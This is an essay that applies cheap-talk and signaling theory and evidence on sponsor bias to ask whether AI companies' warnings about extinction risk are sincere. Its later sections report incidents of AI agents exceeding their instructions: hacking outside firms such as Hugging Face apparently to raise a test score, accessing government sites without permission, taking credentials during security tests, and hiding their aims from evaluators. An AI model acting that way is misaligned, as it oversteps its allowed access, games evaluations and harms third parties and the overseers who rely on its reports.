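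Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who studied when personal criticisms are fair arguments and when they are fallacies, thought that a charge of bias could be reasonable. A biased arguer is less likely to have considered the evidence on both sides, so a listener has grounds to trust the arguer's judgement less and to ask for the evidence itself. The charge becomes unfair when the listener treats it as settling the question. Walton also thought that the kind of conversation matters. Buyers expect a car salesman to be one-sided, and he does nothing wrong by praising his cars. Bias is a problem when someone who is selling something claims to be conducting a neutral inquiry. By that standard, a charge of bias has more force against a system card, the document in which a developer reports its own tests of a model at release, than against a billboard.

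Walton and his colleagues treated expert opinion as "defeasible" evidence, meaning that it supports a conclusion unless other evidence or objections undermine it. The philosopher Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, asks why anyone should assume even that. One answer, based on likelihood ratios, is that an expert's opinion is evidence only to the extent that the expert is more likely to hold and express it when it is true than when it is false.

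Bias also matters less when a speaker gives reasons that others can check. If a company publishes a mathematical proof, a mathematician who can follow it can judge it without knowing who paid for it. A listener who can't follow the proof still has to trust someone, but that can be an independent mathematician rather than the company.

### When talk is cheap

Economists have a theory of when an interested person's words should carry any weight. They call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain the idea with a job applicant, Sally, and an employer, Rayco, which has one demanding job and one undemanding one. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but Rayco considers the two equally likely.

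In Farrell and Rabin's example, Rayco must give Sally either a demanding job or an undemanding one, and only she knows her ability. If she would be bored in the undemanding job when her ability is high and overwhelmed in the demanding one when it is low, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can believe her without proof. But if the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it regardless, she will claim high ability whatever the truth, and Rayco learns nothing from her claim. With the payoffs in the example, Rayco then always gives her the undemanding job. An able Sally loses out even though she is telling the truth, because an untalented Sally would say the same thing. A developer with a dangerous model could be in the same position if its rivals were already calling their harmless models dangerous.

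A listener should give an interested party's claim more weight when the belief that party wants to create depends on the facts. An executive about to sell shares may want investors to think his AI model is extremely powerful whether it is or not. A salesman who hopes a customer will renew a subscription has a weaker motive to exaggerate, because a customer who expects too much will be disappointed and leave.

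That middle case is the subject of the best-known result in the field. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a speaker who knows some quantity and a listener who acts on what the speaker says, where the speaker would always like the action to be somewhat higher than is best for the listener. They proved that in equilibrium (when neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone) the speaker reveals only a range that the true value falls in. (Part of the proof contained errors, but Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission*, corrected it and confirmed the theorem.)

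Suppose, for example, that an AI model's power is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that the company wants customers to believe a figure 0.1 higher than the truth. Customers can't rely on exact claims, because if they subtract 0.1 from whatever the company says, it will add another 0.1. But the company can credibly say "modest" or "powerful" if customers take "modest" to mean anything below 0.3 and "powerful" to mean anything above it. They then assume the midpoint of the range, which is 0.15 for "modest" and 0.65 for "powerful". A company whose model is at 0.25 would like them to believe 0.35. The only exaggeration available, "powerful", would overshoot that by 0.3, while "modest" falls short by only 0.2, so the company tells the truth.

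If the company wanted to exaggerate by only 0.01, the same calculation allows up to seven grades of claim. If it wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, no message would be believable. So when a company makes a precise claim about its own product that nobody can check, the theory gives the listener no reason to trust the precision, though the rough claim may still be informative.

Comparisons can be more believable than absolute claims. Sobel's overview *Signaling Games* (2007) describes work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh showing that a speaker can sometimes credibly say which of two quantities is larger even when nobody would believe a claim about either one alone. A developer that says its model is better at programming than at legal research weakens its pitch to lawyers, to whom it would also like to sell the model.

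The theory has an acknowledged weakness, which is that there is always also an equilibrium in which the listener ignores everything the speaker says, so the speaker may as well babble. Farrell and Rabin think this is absurd when the two share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. They say that people start from what the words usually mean, then ask "Why would she want me to think that?" They also note that people lie less than game theory suggests they should. Both observations justify giving a company's words more weight than the theory alone supports, and they apply better to a frightened researcher writing under his own name than to a press release.

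### Acts that a bluffer would avoid

If listeners give a speaker's words no weight, the speaker can instead do something that would be too expensive for someone who did not believe, or could not back, the claim. Economists call this a costly signal. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out the conditions under which such a signal is informative, using education as the example. Suppose some workers produce 1 unit for an employer and the rest produce 2. The employer can't tell them apart, but it can see how much education they have. Each unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker only ½, because more productive workers learn more easily. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example.

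Suppose an employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The education would cost a less productive worker 1.5, leaving 0.5, so he skips it and takes the 1. It would cost a more productive worker 0.75, leaving 1.25, so she gets it. The employer's belief that educated workers are more productive is therefore correct. The same holds for any requirement between 1 and 2 units. If the employer required only 0.8, the less productive workers would get the education too, and the employer couldn't use it to tell the two groups apart.

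A signal separates honest speakers from bluffers only if bluffers lose more by sending it. If both lose the same amount, bluffers will send it whenever honest speakers do. When a developer stops training a new model, saying the model might escape its control, it loses time and revenue. If it believes its own warning, it also avoids the disaster it expects, so on balance it loses less than a bluffer, which expects no disaster. But a bluffer may also be willing to pause for two weeks if that brings a lot of admiring coverage. The same reasoning applies to staff resignations, where much depends on what the person gave up and what they gained.

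A personal sacrifice by itself is mainly evidence that someone believes what they say. If a researcher resigns over the dangers of AI and gives up valuable shares, listeners should become much more confident that she is sincere. Whether they should also become more worried about AI depends on how likely she would be to hold that belief if it were false, which the size of her sacrifice doesn't show.

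Most real communication mixes statements a speaker can make freely with statements that have consequences if false. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) models speakers who can make both kinds, and finds that as the consequences of misreporting become small, the outcome approaches that of pure cheap talk, where misreporting has no direct consequences. A company can say what it likes on a podcast, but a false statement in a regulatory filing may bring a penalty, so the same sentence deserves more weight in the filing. How much more depends on the size of the penalty and how likely it is to be enforced.

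### What to infer from silence

When a seller can prove a claim, buyers can also learn from its silence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds up to 100 apples and know that the seller has counted what is inside. The seller cannot lie about the number, because anyone can check it after the sale, but it can write a vague label. If the label says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven could have written "at least seven" and charged more. If the label gives no number, they should conclude that the box is empty. A seller who expects this will reveal the exact number.

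The argument holds even for a monopolist with no repeat customers. It requires only a law against lying, or guarantees that make lying pointless, not a law that mandates disclosure.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman with several pieces of data, who may hide any of them but can't falsify them. Buyers respond with what he calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. His result requires that communication cost nothing and that the buyer can tell when the salesman is hiding something.

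AI companies often fail the second condition. Outsiders usually don't know which tests a company ran, so they can't tell whether a missing result was bad or the test was never run. The inference is stronger when they know the information exists. Google must have had the prompt and the logs from the run in which its agents built an operating system, and it released neither. By Grossman's reasoning, readers should suspect that the prompt and logs would make the achievement look smaller. But Google, unlike the apple seller, may have had a commercial reason to keep them private, so readers should be less suspicious than the theory suggests.

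Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each unreported fact is no better than the worst reported one. The same assumption is sensible when a developer's chart shows its model's results on ten tests out of the fifty it could have used. The reader can assume that the other forty results were no better than the weakest one shown, without assuming that they were very bad.

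Some claims can't be checked even if the seller is willing to have them checked. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can verify because nobody knows what "best" means. A claim to have "the most capable model" has the same problem until someone names the task.

Other claims can be checked in only one direction. Sobel points out that a pianist can show that she plays at least as well as she just did, but can't prove that she plays no better, since she might have played badly on purpose. Similarly, a developer can show that its model can find a security flaw, but it has a much harder time showing that the model *can't* help an attacker, because failure on a test might mean only that the testers asked in the wrong way.

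Silence about danger is harder to interpret than silence about quality. An apple seller wants every buyer to believe the number is higher, but an AI company may want investors to think its model is powerful and regulators to think it is safe. Sobel notes that the argument for full disclosure depends on the two sides ranking quality in the same way. Here, investors and regulators don't even agree on what the bad news would be. If a company doesn't publish its tests for dangerous abilities, an investor might infer that the model is weak and a regulator that it is dangerous.

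When a quality is hard to describe, a seller can sometimes guarantee it instead. In Grossman's example, car buyers can't easily judge how well a car is built, but they can see whether it breaks down, so a maker of good cars can promise to pay if it does. Buyers should be suspicious of a seller who offers less than a full warranty. A developer that boasts about its agent's reliability could make a similar promise and charge only for tasks the agent completes. However, Grossman assumes that breakdowns depend only on the quality of the product. An agent's failures also depend on what the customer asks it to do, so an honest developer might reasonably refuse to cover them all.

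### Choosing between experts

Listeners rarely hear from only one source. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He lists five possible sources of evidence: the arguments each side makes, whether other experts agree, how people who can judge expertise rate the two experts (including through degrees and other credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

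A layperson often can't judge the arguments, since they depend on facts that only experts can check. But Goldman thinks a debate can still reveal who knows more. If one expert has an answer to every point and the other leaves several objections unanswered, that is some evidence for the first. He warns against trusting quick, smooth replies, which may show only that the speaker has practised. Marcus appeals to an unanswered objection when he complains that nobody at the laboratories has explained step by step how a hostile machine would kill everyone. His argument would lose its force if someone gave such an explanation and he had no reply.

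Counting the experts on each side is riskier than it looks. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Hearing the guru's opinion from a hundred followers gives a listener no more reason to accept it than hearing it once. He proves this using likelihood ratios. When one expert, X, has already endorsed a claim, the agreement of another, Y, adds evidence only if

P(Y agrees | X believes the claim, and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes the claim, and it is false).

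If Y is just as likely to follow X whether the claim is true or false, the two probabilities cancel and the listener learns nothing more from Y. This holds whether Y follows X always or only 40% of the time.

In the opening example, the restrained company's warning raised the listener's belief from 20% to 43%. A second warning with the same ratio of three, from somebody who had investigated separately, would raise it to 69%. If the second person had only read the company's announcement, belief should stay at 43%. Staff at one laboratory work with the same models and talk to each other every day, and some of them may have applied because they already agreed with its founders. A hundred worried employees therefore provide much less evidence than a hundred independent opinions would. The same is true of a hundred critics who learned the word "criti-hype" from Vinsel's post.

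People don't have to work in isolation for their agreement to count. Goldman counts the agreement of someone who listens to X's reasons, looks hard for objections and ends up agreeing, because that person might have caught a mistake by X. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general and that the formal argument for it makes an illegitimate assumption. One possible exception is a follower who chose the guru after checking how often several gurus had been right, since that choice is some evidence of the guru's reliability.

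Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a layperson can get, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only an expert can judge today. In 2001 few people could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but everyone in the city that day will know. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right probably knows something that others don't. Warnings of extinction can't build a track record this way, because nobody would be left to check a correct one. Laypeople have to rely on the same speaker's predictions about smaller things, such as next year's models, and hope that skill at those carries over to forecasting a catastrophe.

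### What a sponsor does to the evidence

To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the analyses funded by non-profit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. He adds that an interest can distort an honest expert's judgement, so listeners don't have to suspect anyone of lying.

Medical researchers have measured this effect more thoroughly than anyone else. The 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers). At the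 first ratio, if 60 out of 100 independent studies found that some kind of product worked, about 76 out of 100 industry-funded studies would.

The reviewers found that industry studies did no worse than others on most of the standard checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. They did better on blinding (keeping patients and researchers from knowing who received which treatment). But the conclusions of industry studies agreed with their own results only 0.83 times as often as those of other studies. The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checks can't explain.

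Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists ways a sponsor could bias a trial, according to the reviewers: how it frames the question, designs the study, carries it out, analyses the data, chooses which results to report and presents the conclusions. A company can do several of these without breaking any rule, for example by comparing its drug with a weak dose of a rival's. Readers who look only for errors in the trial will miss the choices the company made before it started.

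Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called this "definitive evidence" of bias, but the review graded its evidence as moderate in quality for the results and low for the conclusions. Some of the difference might also come from companies choosing to fund research on better products. With a ratio of 1.27, a favourable sponsored study is less surprising than it would otherwise be and so should move a reader less, though the ratio doesn't make it worthless.

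AI developers probably have more freedom than drug companies to influence the results they publish. Regulators require a drug company to test a new medicine under agreed procedures before selling it, whereas an AI developer can usually choose its own tests and decide afterwards what to publish. The effect found in medicine may therefore differ in size for AI, but its direction is probably the same for claims that a product works well.

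The review does not help in judging claims that a product is dangerous. It had only four papers on harms, and the estimated ratio of 1.37 had a confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.93, so industry studies might have been either more or less favourable than others about side effects.

### Admissions against interest

Many people give extra trust to a statement that hurts the person who makes it. Courts in some countries apply a version of this rule, and may accept second-hand reports of such statements that they would otherwise exclude. Suppose a drug firm announces that its best-selling pill damages the liver. The announcement is strong evidence because the firm would have almost no reason to make it if it were false. If the chance of the announcement is 50% when the pill is harmful and 2% when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 25, and a listener who had thought harm 20% likely should now think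 it 86% likely.

Even for drugs the rule isn't perfect. A firm may list every complaint patients reported, including many the pill didn't cause, because a long list of warnings protects it from lawsuits. And a salesman may admit a small fault so that customers believe him about everything else.

When an AI company says that its model is too powerful to be safe, the statement may please investors as much as it alarms voters and regulators, so nobody can be sure that the company would be unlikely to say it if it were false. A listener who automatically gives the statement extra trust may be making as big a mistake as one who automatically dismisses it as marketing.

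The rule works better for admissions that don't flatter the product. If a developer reports that its agent deleted a customer's files, the company gains little except a reputation for candour. That report deserves more trust than a warning about superintelligence, even if the same people wrote both.

The audience matters too. An executive who tells both investors and legislators that his company's models may soon replace most office workers has spoken against his interest to at least one of those audiences. If he talks to investors about the models' power and to legislators about their safety, he has told each group what suits him, and listeners can learn more from comparing the two speeches than from either one.

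## Documents and conduct as evidence of sincerity

Listeners can compare what executives say now with what they said when they had less to gain. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so nothing either company's founders wrote before ChatGPT's release was an advertisement for today's chatbots. Listeners can also look at what people gave up. In each case, it helps to ask how likely someone would be to write or do the same thing if the warnings were only sales talk.

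### What founders wrote before they had products

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dates his work on AI's risks to 2016. He is referring to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he wrote with five other researchers. Their typical example of a danger is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to finish the job, and they argued that people can discuss such accidents without bringing in superintelligence. The paper is good evidence that Amodei cared about safety long before he could profit from it, but weaker evidence that he already feared extinction.

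Altman's early writing was more dramatic. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

Musk helped found OpenAI and later sued it, and the lawsuit made some of the founders' private emails public. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that nobody could realistically stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Private messages usually deserve more weight than public ones, but Altman was looking for a backer and Musk had already compared AI research to summoning a demon, so Altman had a reason to write this whether or not he was frightened.

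A 2017 email from Ilya Sutskever, another of the founders, is better evidence. He told Musk that the company structure they were discussing could give Musk absolute control over a human-level AI, and that OpenAI existed to prevent that kind of dictatorship. This was unlikely to please a rich donor, and Musk answered by threatening to stop his funding. The email suggests that five years before ChatGPT, the founders really did expect AI to become enormously powerful. But they were worried about a person controlling the AI, whereas Coxon and Hubinger worry about an AI that nobody controls. The lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its beginnings as a charity, so its result doesn't show whether these fears were sincere.

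Reporters also saw some of this worry before it became a public issue. Willison (2023), a programmer and widely read blogger, quoted the journalist Kevin Roose on a visit to Anthropic, where "dread was a dominant theme". Roose felt like a food writer at a restaurant where the staff would talk only about food poisoning. His account differs from a private document because staff know that a visiting reporter will print what they tell him. Still, a company can coach a spokesman more easily than everyone a reporter meets.

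### The share prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to file a prospectus that lists the risks. If the prospectus contains a false statement or omits something important, investors can sue the company, its directors and the executives who signed it. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026.

Anthropic wrote in its SEC filing that people "both within our organization" and outside it had raised concerns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). This reports only that some people have these concerns, so it would be true even if every executive thought them unfounded. The State of AI, a news site, had predicted that Anthropic's lawyers would translate the danger into regulation, reputation and liability.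 They did much of this, but they also left the existential risk in. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes a passage about an accident with any advanced AI, including a rival's, which goes on to list reputational damage, public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses".

The prospectus is a weaker test of whether these warnings are sincere than it seems, because investors who lose money can sue a company for hiding a risk but have little reason to sue it for overstating one. Anthropic's lawyers would have wanted the sentence included whether or not Amodei believed it, since employees had already made such claims in public and omitting them would have been legally risky.

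The length of the warnings is also weak evidence of sincerity. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing and 38 in SpaceX's, which is more than 250 pages long. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, gives word counts of about 69,800 for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta. However, Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company with no threat to humanity to disclose, wrote 50,400 words.

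The hedged wording of Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence about whether the company's extinction warnings are aimed at investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who takes the danger very seriously, concludes from a close reading that Anthropic plays it down "quite a lot" and tries to sound like a normal company. A company that used the danger to raise money would be expected to emphasize it more in its prospectus, which investors' lawyers read. A critic could reply that Amodei is dramatic in essays, where he risks nothing, and careful where a mistake could land him in court.

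The more valuable statements in the prospectus describe past events. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One found a password, gained administrator access, collected more credentials and looked at somebody's personal information. Anthropic also told investors that its safeguards were incomplete and that people had got round them. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that Anthropic expects its ability to measure how well its models behave may decline, because the models are getting better at hiding their aims. A false claim about a past event would be easier to expose than a false worry, and a customer choosing between suppliers would not find such a claim reassuring.

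Even so, some of these admissions contain a boast. Anthropic wrote that its best models can meaningfully help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, which implies that the models are good at chemistry and biology. It also told investors that AI would change the economy more than electricity or the internet did. Ortutay writes that the combination of AI's enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point.

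### A resignation before the shares vested

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there. According to Axios' *Scoop*, employees must stay for six months before they own any of their promised shares, so he left with none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told the site.

The timing of his resignation is strong evidence of his sincerity. Anyone who wanted both the money and the attention could have kept quiet for two months, collected the first shares and then resigned. Other researchers have left over safety, but Axios notes that they had worked for years and presumably had their shares by then.

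Coxon still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so his remark about having nothing to gain is true only of Anthropic. Stories about all-powerful AI could raise the value of those shares, but his criticism of OpenAI suggests that this was not his aim. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that neither company was acting responsibly and that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He also asked researchers at both companies to think about whether they should carry on.

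Coxon might have wanted fame rather than money. His post has had over 115 million views, which would help anyone launching a book or a campaign a lot. However, he could not have expected this when he wrote it, because similar resignations had drawn far less attention. Jan Leike's from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Lichtenberg thinks that public anger about data centres helped Coxon's post to spread. Lichtenberg also warns that a claim can seem more plausible just because it keeps appearing, so its reach is no reason to believe it.

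Some sceptics suggested that Anthropic had staged the resignation ahead of its share sale, but that is hard to reconcile with what followed. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Staging a resignation that could prompt such a bill would be a strange risk for a company about to ask the public for money. American law also restricts how a company can promote itself before a share sale, so a secret publicity campaign would have risked legal trouble as well as damage to its reputation.

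Coxon's loss of his shares is evidence mainly of his own sincerity. He also claimed that his colleagues believe AI could kill everyone, and staff who still work at Anthropic have supported him on this. Joe Benton, a safety researcher there, called the account "broadly accurate". Hubinger's support is more persuasive because he added that Anthropic has no plan yet for controlling superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Someone trying to impress investors would have done better to say that the danger was huge and that Anthropic had it under control.

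### Amodei's essays

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), the first of four long essays he published that year on AI policy and risk, warned against "doomerism", by which he meant treating the risks in a quasi-religious way and calling for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called the essay as much a marketing message as a prophecy, because Anthropic's safety work also makes its models more controllable, which businesses pay for. He did not think the essay insincere. In it, Amodei said that all of Anthropic's founders had promised to give away 80% of their wealth. If they keep the promise, it weakens the idea that he is frightening people to get rich, though the remaining fifth would still be a very large fortune. Keeping it would not show whether he believes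 in the danger.

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a law that would require outside experts to test powerful models for four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research) and let the government block or reverse a release that failed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse him of using frightening scenarios as a marketing ploy or of trying to lock in Anthropic's lead.

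The lock-in theory is somewhat plausible, because expensive tests are a bigger burden for small companies than for Anthropic, which already runs many of them. But by June Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the Trump administration, so Amodei was asking to give an unfriendly government a power it could have used against his own products. He wanted protections against political favouritism, and he may have thought the bill would never pass. Even so, if he had not believed in the danger, he would have had safer ways to hinder his competitors.

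The September essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), asked the whole industry to slow down. Amodei gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and in July a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies that nobody had told them to attack. They hacked the AI company Hugging Face among others, apparently to get a better score on a test. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

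1. Every leading developer gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on how quickly they improve their models.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, such as China.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that Altman agreed and promised outside evaluators similar access at OpenAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but he was not disinterested, because Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was arguing for concentrating power in Anthropic.

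Anthropic gives up nothing under the second and third steps unless others agree, and it would benefit if they did. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would allow more safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A market leader that did not believe in the danger might also want everyone to slow down together.

The first step is better evidence of sincerity, because evaluators with desks in Anthropic's offices would be well placed to find out if the company were exaggerating how dangerous its models are. But this is true only if they are independent, which Karpf (2026) doubts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He argues that if Anthropic's backers pay the evaluators as well as engineers, they depend on the company, and if they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron while it was hiding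 its debts, and thinks that supervision works in banking because the government requires it.

Karpf believes that Amodei means what he writes, but that the concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes this as its second pause in three months. OpenAI had first paused some of its training after the July attack on Hugging Face, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that it also moved resources to safety work. Before the second pause, the company disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions again, this time by accessing government websites without permission.

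An eleven-day pause is stronger evidence of sincerity than an essay, but OpenAI had other reasons to stop. Its agents had broken into government sites, so a sensible lawyer would have recommended a halt, whatever the executives thought about extinction. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, points out that when Altman raised the idea of a joint pause with rivals, OpenAI had just stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it could not serve them all. A pause in training costs a company less than it appears to if the company can use the idle chips to serve paying customers.

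OpenAI's later conduct helps to separate the explanations. A company that paused only for show could have restarted as before. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that it now trains its leading models without live internet access and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These changes make research less convenient, so they suggest that OpenAI is seriously worried about its agents escaping from tests, a problem it has already had. They are much weaker evidence about whether its executives expect a catastrophe.

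OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who runs its safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) explains in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which the company had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI was admitting a problem, but also advertising the model, since customers want agents that don't give up. The announcement helped the company look responsible a day before AI executives met President Trump to discuss safety. But OpenAI's annual developer conference was also the next day, and the company would have wanted something new to release there.

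### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War then labeled the company a supply chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August. In September a divided appeals court upheld the label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

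Anthropic lost government business and, according to Nolan's account of the prospectus, warned investors that the fight could do "significant reputational harm" and make other customers hesitate. It might have expected to win some admirers, including engineers who would rather not build weapons, and may not have expected the government to go so far. But when the government did, Anthropic went to court rather than give in. This is some of the best evidence that its leaders are willing to lose money over a principle.

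The principle, though, is about what people do with AI. An executive could refuse to help with mass surveillance and still think stories about rogue machines are absurd. So the dispute isn't direct evidence about extinction, though it makes Anthropic's other statements somewhat more believable, as keeping an expensive promise would for any company.

### Promises that the companies changed

Anthropic's best-known promise is its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, which tied the training of more powerful models to stronger safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a Substack essay on the policy's history, reports that Anthropic's staff told one critic more than a dozen times that it "binds them to a mast", as Ulysses had himself tied up so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. But the policy only implied that Anthropic would pause and never explicitly promised it. From the beginning,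 it also included a clause that allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some of its numerical limits with vaguer ones, and within a week SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. In February 2026 Time reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. Critics quoted in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, also accuse Anthropic of making its changes quietly, including removing a commitment to plan for pauses.

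A company that never believed in the danger would weaken its promises when they became inconvenient, but one that did believe in it might do the same if it thought that stopping alone would only hand the lead to somebody worse. The 2023 clause shows that Anthropic had this excuse ready from the start. According to the essay, each change happened at a higher valuation, but this is weak evidence of insincerity because Anthropic's valuation has grown so fast that the same would be true of almost any change. If the critics are right that Anthropic made the changes quietly, that is harder to excuse, because a company that sincerely thought its old promises were mistaken would have had good reason to explain why.

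The policy's history should also affect how much readers trust new promises. Amodei's November essay lists further voluntary steps, which Anthropic hopes to formalise over time, but voluntary steps are easier to take back than laws.

### Lobbying

If executives believe that AI could kill everyone, we might expect them to welcome laws that make it safer. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, thinks that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat rules in several states, including Massachusetts, that would have required outside audits. Mikhail Samin, a critic who writes on AI safety forums, makes a similar accusation against Anthropic in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*. He says that it lobbied against making safety policies like its own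 compulsory and mostly did not support SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. He also claims that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, is much less frank about existential risk with officials than in public.

If Samin is right about Clark, that counts seriously against the company, because officials are the people a sincere believer would most want to convince. But Samin's post includes no record of the conversations, and he mainly advises readers to ask the officials.

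Amodei answered the wider charge in his June essay, arguing that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so early laws might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and helped to pass them in California, New York and Illinois. Now that the risks are clearer, he wants binding rules. Someone who fears AI could reasonably hold this position, but it would also suit someone who doesn't, because it delays the expensive rules. The test will be whether Anthropic lobbies for a bill that would hurt it. Karpf thinks the company has only ever backed regulation that gives it an advantage.

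Opposition to a particular bill is weak evidence of what someone believes, since a person who fears AI can still think a law is badly written. OpenAI's efforts against outside audits are stronger evidence, because compulsory audits would have bound its competitors too. Altman promised to let in outside evaluators only afterwards, in response to Amodei's September essay.

### Racing on, and going public

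Newport's complaint that the people who issue the warnings keep building AI is accurate. On 28 August, ten days after Time reported that OpenAI was slowing its training, the company began to train a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Anthropic's behaviour is as hard to reconcile with its words. In September Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build better AI "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's prospectus, published six weeks later, makes AI that builds better AI the core of the business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this.

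The companies reply that none of them can slow down alone. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories blamed "intense competitive pressure" for the laboratories' inability to slow down individually. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to write the text, so signing it was not brave, but the argument still deserves an answer.

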